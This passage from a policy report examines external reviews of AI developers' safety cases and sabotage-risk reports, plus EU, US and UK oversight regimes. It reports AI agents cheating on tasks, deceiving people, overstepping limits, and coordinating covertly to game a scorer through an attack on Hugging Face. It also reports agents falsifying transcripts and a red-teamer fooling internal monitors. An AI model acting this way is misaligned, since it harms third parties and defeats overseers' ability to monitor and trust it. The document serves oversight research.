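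The second check concerned computing power. Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much more "effective compute" it had used to train Opus 4 than to train an earlier model. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computation. The smaller the increase, the less likely it is that the new model has unexpected abilities. METR had to trust Anthropic's estimates because it couldn't verify them directly. The estimates were also among the few redacted details that mattered to METR's opinion, so readers had to rely on METR's judgment of them.

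METR repeated the exercise with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which ran from 11 February to 4 March. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and let METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its report. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. One significant issue was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning as the main way a model might acquire dangerous goals, although earlier stages of training could plausibly produce them too. The other was that Anthropic hadn't said clearly enough what capabilities a model would need to carry out sabotage.

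Anthropic's private answers to METR sometimes eased one concern but raised another. Anthropic had tested whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and reported a score it found concerning. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in other experiments in the report.

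METR's largest remaining doubt was whether Anthropic's alignment tests, which look for bad goals and behaviour, were sensitive enough. The tests had missed some mild misbehaviour that appeared elsewhere. METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although it hadn't looked for cheating in exactly the same way both times. It marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from such tests. METR still accepted the overall conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

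### A conclusion that METR accepted on other evidence

Experience after release mattered even more in METR's next review, which covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on the danger that a model could automate research. Such a model might greatly speed up AI development, or do dangerous work in fields such as biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace the company's entry-level researchers, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low.

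Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests in this area, so Anthropic could no longer use them to show that the model lacked the ability. The company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the tools around it.

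Anthropic gave METR the questionnaire from its survey of 16 employees and some details of how it had handled the answers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), conducted from 6 March to 27 April, finds several faults in the survey. One is that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have looked the same whether all 16 privately put the chance at 40% or at 1%. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any number.

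The survey's wording may also have steered employees' answers. Employees read at the start that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model needed the company's next safety level, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see". More generally, METR's earlier randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical that people judge such effects well.

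Of the 16 survey respondents, three at first said the replacement was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It didn't question the other 11, whose answers implied low risk. METR saw only summaries of the conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

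One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, but Anthropic counted the missing answer as negative. The accurate result was that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one hadn't answered. METR's March review, relying on Anthropic's published account, had repeated that all five changed their answers to negative ones. METR learned otherwise only when it examined the survey more closely for the second review.

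Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument. METR pointed out that AI could speed up AI progress enormously without fully automating research, if it did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the research direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields without explaining why it would be automated first. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted an explicit argument.

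METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate, and wrote that on that evidence alone it would likely have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had passed without a credible report that the model had automated any of the dangerous fields.

METR agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, and said explicitly that its agreement didn't cover the newer Claude Mythos Preview. It didn't confirm that Anthropic had a reliable way to tell a model that can automate research from one that can't. This will matter when Anthropic has a more capable model to assess, because the same method could give the wrong answer even though its answer for Opus 4.6 was right. For example, if sixteen employees each saw a 45% chance that the next model could automate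 research, a survey would also show that none of them thought it likely.

Another problem is that some of the evidence became available only after release. METR could accept a weak argument in April because the public had in effect been testing Opus 4.6 since February. A reviewer who had to give an opinion before the release wouldn't have had this evidence, and it doesn't exist for a model that a company uses only internally.

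METR's grades can also hide the difference between a conclusion METR agrees with and one the developer has supported well. METR found no critical issues in the section, but it calls an issue critical only when the issue makes it disagree with the conclusion. It wrote that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have marked some issues critical if the answers hadn't satisfied it. A badly supported claim can therefore have no critical issues if the reviewer has other reasons to think it is true. The grades for analytical rigour, on which the section's main claims did poorly, are a better guide to how well a developer assesses risk.

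In the updated version of its review, METR does not criticize how Anthropic presented its evidence, because METR assumed that Anthropic would correct the survey count. METR recommends the original version, which describes the report as Anthropic first wrote it. A reader who saw only the updated review would learn about the missing answer from an appendix.

### A safety case read from outside

Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of it by six outsiders. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months across the group. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise relied mostly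 on public documents.

The safety case argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer didn't intend. This conclusion follows from two premises. The first is that a model can cause severe harm this way only if it is as stealthy as the most skilled humans and has basic situational awareness, meaning that it understands what it is and where it is running. The second is that tests show Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

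The reviewers found the first step poorly supported. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from seriously harming the company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. Its evidence for this was a short paragraph. Barrett and colleagues offered two counterexamples in which serious harm required no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code and lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended orders.

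These examples don't quite refute the claim. Both were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But they do show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls and do enormous damage, and a model with access to the right system could perhaps make such a change on purpose.

For the second step, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the particular tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked this ability in real use. Their findings on situational awareness were similar.

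Much of the trouble came from what the safety case left undefined. It never defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own definition. They took it to mean a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills 100 to 1,000 people or causes thousands of casualties. The safety case also didn't specify whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory. It covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by one research team or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls products such as Android and Search. The reviewers also wanted to know when the argument would stop being valid, since Google DeepMind was trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence was supposed to make the model safe.

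Barrett and colleagues then wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case doesn't justify its conclusion. In the first, they argued that the tests were insufficient evidence because Google DeepMind hadn't shown that the model was performing as well as it could, the tests of situational awareness covered a narrow range, and poor performance on a set of tasks doesn't prove that a dangerous ability is absent. In the second, they argued against relying on human oversight because AI systems work faster than employees, produce more than people can read, and may all make the same mistake at once, while the people watching them get tired and come to trust them. In the third, they argued that testing a product is never enough by itself. Aviation and nuclear power also require evidence about the organisation and how it works, and the safety case had none.

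The reviewers held the document to the standard they would expect for a decision to deploy a model, but they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it that way. If it was only exploratory research, some of the criticism is too harsh. They also deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the authors' natural bias toward showing that it was safe. They praised Google DeepMind for publishing the document and called it unusually explicit about its weaknesses. They thought most of the gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

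The reviewers found serious problems early. With closer contact with the developer, they could then have sent the case back and asked for the missing information. Instead, they spent much of the four months reconstructing material the developer might already have had, such as a description of the system and a list of ways it could cause harm. They commented once, on a finished document, whereas METR commented on reports that Anthropic was still revising.

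### Risks inside the companies

Both Google DeepMind's safety case and Anthropic's sabotage reports dealt with models that a company's own staff use. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that this kind of use faces limited outside oversight and that developers have no standard way to report on it. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a plan to go beyond reviewing one company's document at a time by assessing each company as a whole at regular intervals and combining the results.

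METR published its *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026. It had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR assessed whether the companies' AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR made its own assessment rather than reviewing someone else's, although much of the evidence came from the companies.

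According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. They couldn't have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running despite a serious effort to shut it down. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to seem to finish. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

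A METR employee who spent three weeks inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving model. He disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, finding several previously unknown vulnerabilities, Charnock and colleagues report. But the monitors would have caught him almost at once if they had been able to read his notes and brainstorming. Monitors can usually read a model's written reasoning, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what he did.

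This conclusion depends on models having to write down their long chains of reasoning, and on their doing so honestly. METR had information about the models' architecture to support the first point. For the second, it ran some of its own experiments but also used the companies' statements that they hadn't intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Anthropic's mistaken checklist answer in 2025 was about nearly the same subject.

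METR also predicted that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on their ability to exploit flaws in software. Perhaps 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a place to leave messages for each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many about how to cheat. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

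The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. The attack shows how much can happen before a company starts looking, but it doesn't contradict METR's finding in May, which was about earlier agents and a company that was actively looking for them.

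OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on the six days they spent at its offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned, whether they hid what they were doing, and whether the design of the test had contributed. The agreement excluded other questions that outsiders might care about just as much, including how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its own investigation and planned repairs were any good. It also excluded the unsanctioned message boards that agents had been using in training since May.

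The inquiry gave an independent account of what the agents did, but it did not review OpenAI's assessment of itself. OpenAI wrote a separate report, partly informed by the outside investigators' work. The investigators did not see that report before publication and never checked its claims.

Wijk and colleagues interviewed nine OpenAI researchers but couldn't search the company's data and had to request it. They first received about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. They later received 1,196, which OpenAI had found with a simple search for any agent that used the main message board. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that sent each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They write that each return visit substantially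 deepened their understanding and led them to revise their report. If they had stopped after the two days originally planned, they would have published a less accurate report.

The investigation had other limits. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious, but they couldn't rule out less obvious ones. The AI agents that did most of the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators expected that they had missed some errors in this analysis. They saw no sign that these agents had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

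### What so few reviews can show

The sample consists of six reviews: the three of Anthropic's reports described above, the review of Google DeepMind's safety case, the cross-company report and the Hugging Face inquiry. METR or its staff worked on five of them. The developers chose to take part, or in Google DeepMind's case to publish something that outsiders could criticise. Nobody knows how many requests for access companies have turned down. Outside review was optional even at Anthropic, which accounts for half the sample. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, had the authority to request an external review but hadn't done so when the company published its August 2026 risk report.

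Most of the developers also had some power over what the reviewers published. The terms below come from the three METR reviews of Anthropic's reports and from the investigators at OpenAI.

| What the outsiders examined | What the developer could do to their text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report | Review it before publication, to protect confidential information | Anthropic changed nothing |
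| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Redact sensitive information, or veto the whole review | METR reworded one minor issue so that it revealed less |
| Automated-research section | Redact sensitive information, or veto the whole review | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| Hugging Face attack | Redact non-public information, apart from the scope and terms of the inquiry | OpenAI redacted details of how it trained and used the main model, and suggested edits that the investigators partly adopted |

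Anthropic never used its veto on these reviews, and it let METR tell the public that the 2026 reviews were under way, so people would probably have noticed if one had gone unpublished. But a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may soften a criticism without being asked, and a list of redactions wouldn't reveal that change. METR wants future agreements to cover redactions only.

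Outside reviewers have found real errors, and developers have corrected at least some of them, including the account of training pressure. One clear example is enough to show that this happens, but estimating how often outsiders miss errors takes more evidence. They do miss some. METR, for example, repeated the wrong survey result in March before it found the mistake.

The sample is also a poor guide to how reviewers behave when a developer's main conclusion is wrong. METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion all three times. The conclusions may have been correct, which is plausible for models with limited abilities. Alternatively, Anthropic may have offered for review only reports it was fairly sure of, or METR may have given it the benefit of the doubt. Three agreements do little to distinguish these explanations. Distinguishing them would require a case in which the developer's main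 conclusion was wrong and the reviewer had a chance to notice.

Barrett and colleagues, who had the least contact with the developer, wrote the most critical review of a developer's argument. Their limited contact may not be the reason, because they also had less information, used a different method and deliberately looked for reasons to reject the case. METR dropped some of its objections to the Opus 4.6 report after private explanations from Anthropic, and Google DeepMind might have answered some of Barrett and colleagues' objections in the same way. Barrett and colleagues also worried that public criticism could discourage developers from publishing safety cases, which would make later samples of published cases even more selective.

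No model's release depended on any of these reviews. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 were in public use before METR finished its reviews, and the OpenAI inquiry began after the damage at Hugging Face. The reviews therefore provide no evidence about whether a company would delay a valuable product because an outsider objected, or how frank it would be with a reviewer it hadn't chosen.

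## Which laws put a regulator behind the developer's assessment?

Every reviewer in the previous section depended on what a developer chose to publish or show. A law can change this by giving a public body the power to demand the assessment, and perhaps to stop a release. Of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, only the EU had written both powers into a law on frontier models by early December 2026. American states mostly require developers to publish and report. The US federal government relies on voluntary testing, but in June 2026 it used export law against two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone.

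### The EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps).

Article 55 leaves the first assessment to the provider, the Act's word for the developer. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission supervises this through its AI Office, which is a full regulator.

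Suppose the fictional company's break-in model falls under these rules, and the AI Office doubts the claim that the model breaks into fewer than twenty networks. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the company's documents, including its test results. If those don't resolve the doubt, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, Article 93 lets the Commission require the company to reduce the risk. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with annual sales of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

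The Act doesn't require the Commission's approval or a waiting period before a release. A provider that thinks its assessment is good enough can put the model on the market, so the Commission will usually be reacting to a model that people already use.

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In early December 2026, four months after the enforcement powers took effect, no fine or recall under them was publicly known, so it is too early to judge how closely the AI Office reads what developers send it or how much evidence it would want before recalling a popular model.

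### The model report and the outside evaluator

Most of the practical detail on Article 55 of the EU AI Act is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. A provider that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't must convince the Commission by other means. Meta announced that month that it would not sign, but the Act still applies to it.

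Signatories must write a Safety and Security Model Report for each model with systemic risk. The report describes the model, explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, and documents how the company identified, analysed and reduced them. The company must give this self-assessment to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. It may deliver the full report up to 15 business days after the model's release if the AI Office has received an interim version and considers that the company is acting in good faith.

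Appendix 3.5 of the Code also requires signatories to have adequately qualified independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to testing by their own staff. The company attaches any reports from these evaluators to its Model Report, so the AI Office receives their findings even if the public never sees them.

A company doesn't need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full assessment. The second is if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

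Both exceptions seem reasonable. Repeating every test after a small update would waste the time of the few people who can do this work, and a company can't hire evaluators if none are available. But the first exception depends on the company's own comparison of its old and new models. If the fictional company's tests understate what its models can do, they will probably do so for both models, and the new one will look no more dangerous than the old. The company must justify using an exception in the Model Report, so the AI Office can object, but only if it notices that the comparison is weak.

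### Internal control and notified bodies

The AI Act treats a second group of systems differently. It classes them as high-risk because of their uses, such as hiring, grading students, scoring credit or identifying people by their faces. The duties for these systems do not apply yet, but the Act already sets out two ways for a provider to show that it meets them.

Under the internal-control route, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the system on sale. No outside body has to review the documentation first. Most of the listed uses, including hiring, will follow this route. National authorities can investigate later and order a system off the market.

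On the other route, the provider needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products. Many notified bodies are private companies, and the provider pays for the check. The body examines the quality system and documentation. It can look at the training data, demand more tests or run them itself, and inspect the trained model if other checks aren't enough. If it refuses a certificate, the provider can't lawfully sell the system. Biometric systems need this check unless the provider has fully applied the official European standards or specifications that cover them.

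A face-recognition system may need approval from an outside organisation, called a notified body, before it is sold in the EU, but a frontier model that could help with a cyberattack does not. This difference comes partly from how the EU has long regulated products. Notified bodies work best when they have settled standards to check against, as they do for lifts and toys, but few such standards exist for frontier models.

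### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and state how much third-party evaluators were involved.

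Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, by default every three months. Outsiders otherwise rarely see this internal use.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the approach as one in which the law relies on companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and lets public bodies verify their claims. Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy and write that it should not be the final policy.

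So far the law relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their assessments. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no right to test a model or inspect the logs behind a summary, and nobody in the state can use the law to block a release. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is not much for companies of this size. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over incidents that had already happened, but officials did not have to review any assessment before the models came into use.

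New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows a similar plan from January 2027, with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Schwab, in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, argues that the office lacks the necessary expertise and that the Act leaves outside assessment almost entirely to the developer. A developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to choose careful evaluators or send their findings to the state.

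Schwab also objects that the Act gives companies an incentive to promise less, because breaking their own framework violates the Act and weaker promises carry less legal risk. The same objection applies to SB 53. Publication might counter this incentive if customers or journalists punished weak frameworks, but the frameworks that SaferAI scored poorly in 2025 were already public.

Illinois's SB 315 will require developers to have an outside audit every year from 2028, while California and New York only ask them to describe the outside checks they use. Because the annual audits are not tied to particular releases, auditors will mostly be examining decisions that the company has already carried out.

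### Testing by agreement

Neither the UK AI Security Institute nor the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a regulator. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. No statute gives either of them the power to enter a company's premises, demand a model, fine anyone or delay a release. They can ask for access, test the models that developers agree to share, tell developers what they found and advise their governments.

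CAISI had still completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. In classified settings, staff at a public institute can compare a model with attack methods that the government keeps secret, which most private evaluators can't do.

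Meta was not among the five participating developers, although Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part. In late June, the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026). Officials could press Meta in public but could not require it to sign.

An institute without a statute also has little protection from its own government. CAISI's previous director, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the post after four days. White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. Lawmakers have drafted bills to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, but none had passed by May.

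On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that added a second voluntary channel. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

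The order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licences, clearance or permits. The benchmark deals only with cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in biology but ordinary at hacking would not be covered. The 30 days are for access, and agencies don't have to review the developer's own assessment in that time, though they could ask to see it.

The agencies finished the framework in August, but the White House had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition of advocacy groups had asked for its release the day before, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). There is a case for keeping the benchmark secret, since publishing it would help developers train for the test and show adversaries what the government worries about. The case for keeping the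 procedure secret is much weaker, because unless it is published, outsiders can't tell what a company has agreed to when it announces that the government examined its model.

### How Washington got two models switched off

The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence for two new models, ten days after an order that disclaimed any licensing of new models.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received the government's letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not exclude only foreign nationals at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

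The power came from export law. Commerce can require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad, and it can impose that requirement on a single company through a private letter, known as an "is-informed" letter. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

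The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds the letter cited. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, covers items that might be diverted to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

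Mayer Brown reads both grounds as stretching the existing rules. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights (the numbers that training produces) or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely over the internet is not an export if no technology or code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought Commerce lacked it. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person in the world. The firm accepts that the concern had some factual basis, given the models' reported capabilities in cyber operations.

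An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to annul the directive, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It then withdrew the controls on both models after reassessing the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By 1 July, Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Because the controls lasted less than three weeks, a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

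The episode is a peculiar example of two-layer assurance. According to Anthropic, the US government, the UK institute and several private organisations had tested Fable's safeguards before its launch. Counting the work of Anthropic's own teams, the testing took thousands of hours, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that broadly defeats the safeguards. The government then acted on a report of a narrower method, which Anthropic said had turned up only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Outsiders can't judge who was right about the danger, because this is the company's own account and the government did not publish its evidence.

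But the objection about procedure doesn't depend on that. Commerce did not have to find a fault in Anthropic's assessment, explain how to fix it, or hear from the company before acting. Anthropic wrote that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts, and that this process did not meet those standards. The officials who could stop a deployment in an emergency had not tested the model and had no duty to consult the tests.

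The brake may still affect how voluntary the other arrangements are. On the day of the second letter, another developer released new models to a small group of trusted partners first, at the government's request. It called this a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. The developer had good reason to agree, because a competitor had just lost its two best models overnight.

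### What Congress might do

In 2026 members of Congress and one developer put forward several schemes that would make review compulsory. None was law by early December.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes closest to a licence. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it and before releasing a substantially changed version. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that they would also hand over information about the model's training, its safety tests and their plans for deployment. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

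The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and release would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government didn't finish in time, the developer could go ahead with the release.

This deadline prevents an agency from blocking a product simply by doing nothing, but it also gives an unfinished review the same effect as a favourable one. If three developers submitted models in the same month and the NSA had staff to review two, the third model could reach the public without anyone's approval. If the review period began before a developer had handed over everything, a slow developer would benefit from its own delay. Gottheimer argues that private testers can't substitute for the government here because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

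The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, relies on private auditors instead. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July with support from both parties. The largest developers would have to adopt risk-management frameworks, undergo independent audits, report incidents and carry out continuing assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The article, which describes the sponsors' summary, mentions no approval before release. The bill would also set uniform national standards, which its sponsors want to replace differing state rules. This could reduce assurance if the federal audits are weaker than those a state would require.

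Senator Maria Cantwell outlined a policy framework in October under which independent auditors would verify that a developer meets federal safeguards before it releases a covered model, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the standards, according to MeriTalk. She has not yet turned the framework into a bill.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays reporting by Politico, describes a bill drafted by Anthropic. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it to Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington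 to suspend the model.

A model would qualify for suspension only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. No other part of the government could suspend a model. The letter of June 2026 would probably have failed under these rules, because no judge approved it and a narrow jailbreak that exposes minor flaws is far from a billion-dollar risk.

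Anthropic has an obvious interest in such limits, though a court hearing would protect its competitors too and make the government show its evidence. The draft would also override certain state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### Where a private auditor does the reviewing

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, has four layers, none of which involves a regulator. A company sets up controls, an internal team checks that they work, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks again, and a board committee receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems. The government appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super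 Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive attended the ceremony but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

The accord relies unusually heavily on private reviewers for second-layer work, but they do much of it in the other schemes too. As the table shows, the developer makes the first assessment in every scheme except export control, which doesn't require one.

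| Arrangement | Who reviews | What the reviewer may demand | Can it stop a release? | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The AI Office; private evaluators test first under the Code | Documents, the model, source code | Yes, by restriction, withdrawal or recall; no approval beforehand | Enforceable since August; no publicly known fine or recall |
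| EU AI Act, high-risk, internal control | Nobody before sale; national authorities later | Documents and data | Only by ordering the system off the market | Duties do not apply yet |
| EU AI Act, high-risk, notified body | A notified body, often private | Documents, data, more tests | Yes, by refusing a certificate | Duties do not apply yet |
| California, SB 53 | State offices receive reports | Incident reports and risk summaries | No | State sued OpenAI over incidents in November |
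| New York, RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Published framework and incident reports | No | Applies from January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | An auditor | A yearly audit | Not through the audit | Audits start in 2028 |
| US testing agreements and June order | CAISI, the NSA and other agencies | Nothing; developers volunteer access | No | CAISI had done over 40 assessments by May |
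| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | Nothing; developers volunteer access | No | Tests models by agreement |
| White House accord | An external auditor; no common government appointee | What the company agrees to | No | Signed in September |
| US export controls | Commerce Department | A licence application | In effect, yes; the legal basis is disputed | Used against Anthropic in June, then withdrawn |
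| American AI Security Act (bill) | The NSA | The model, training information, safety tests | Yes, unless it misses its deadline | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Independent auditors | Audits and continuing assessments | No such power in the reported summary | Not law |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered private evaluators | Periodic evaluations | A federal judge can, if Commerce asks | Not law |

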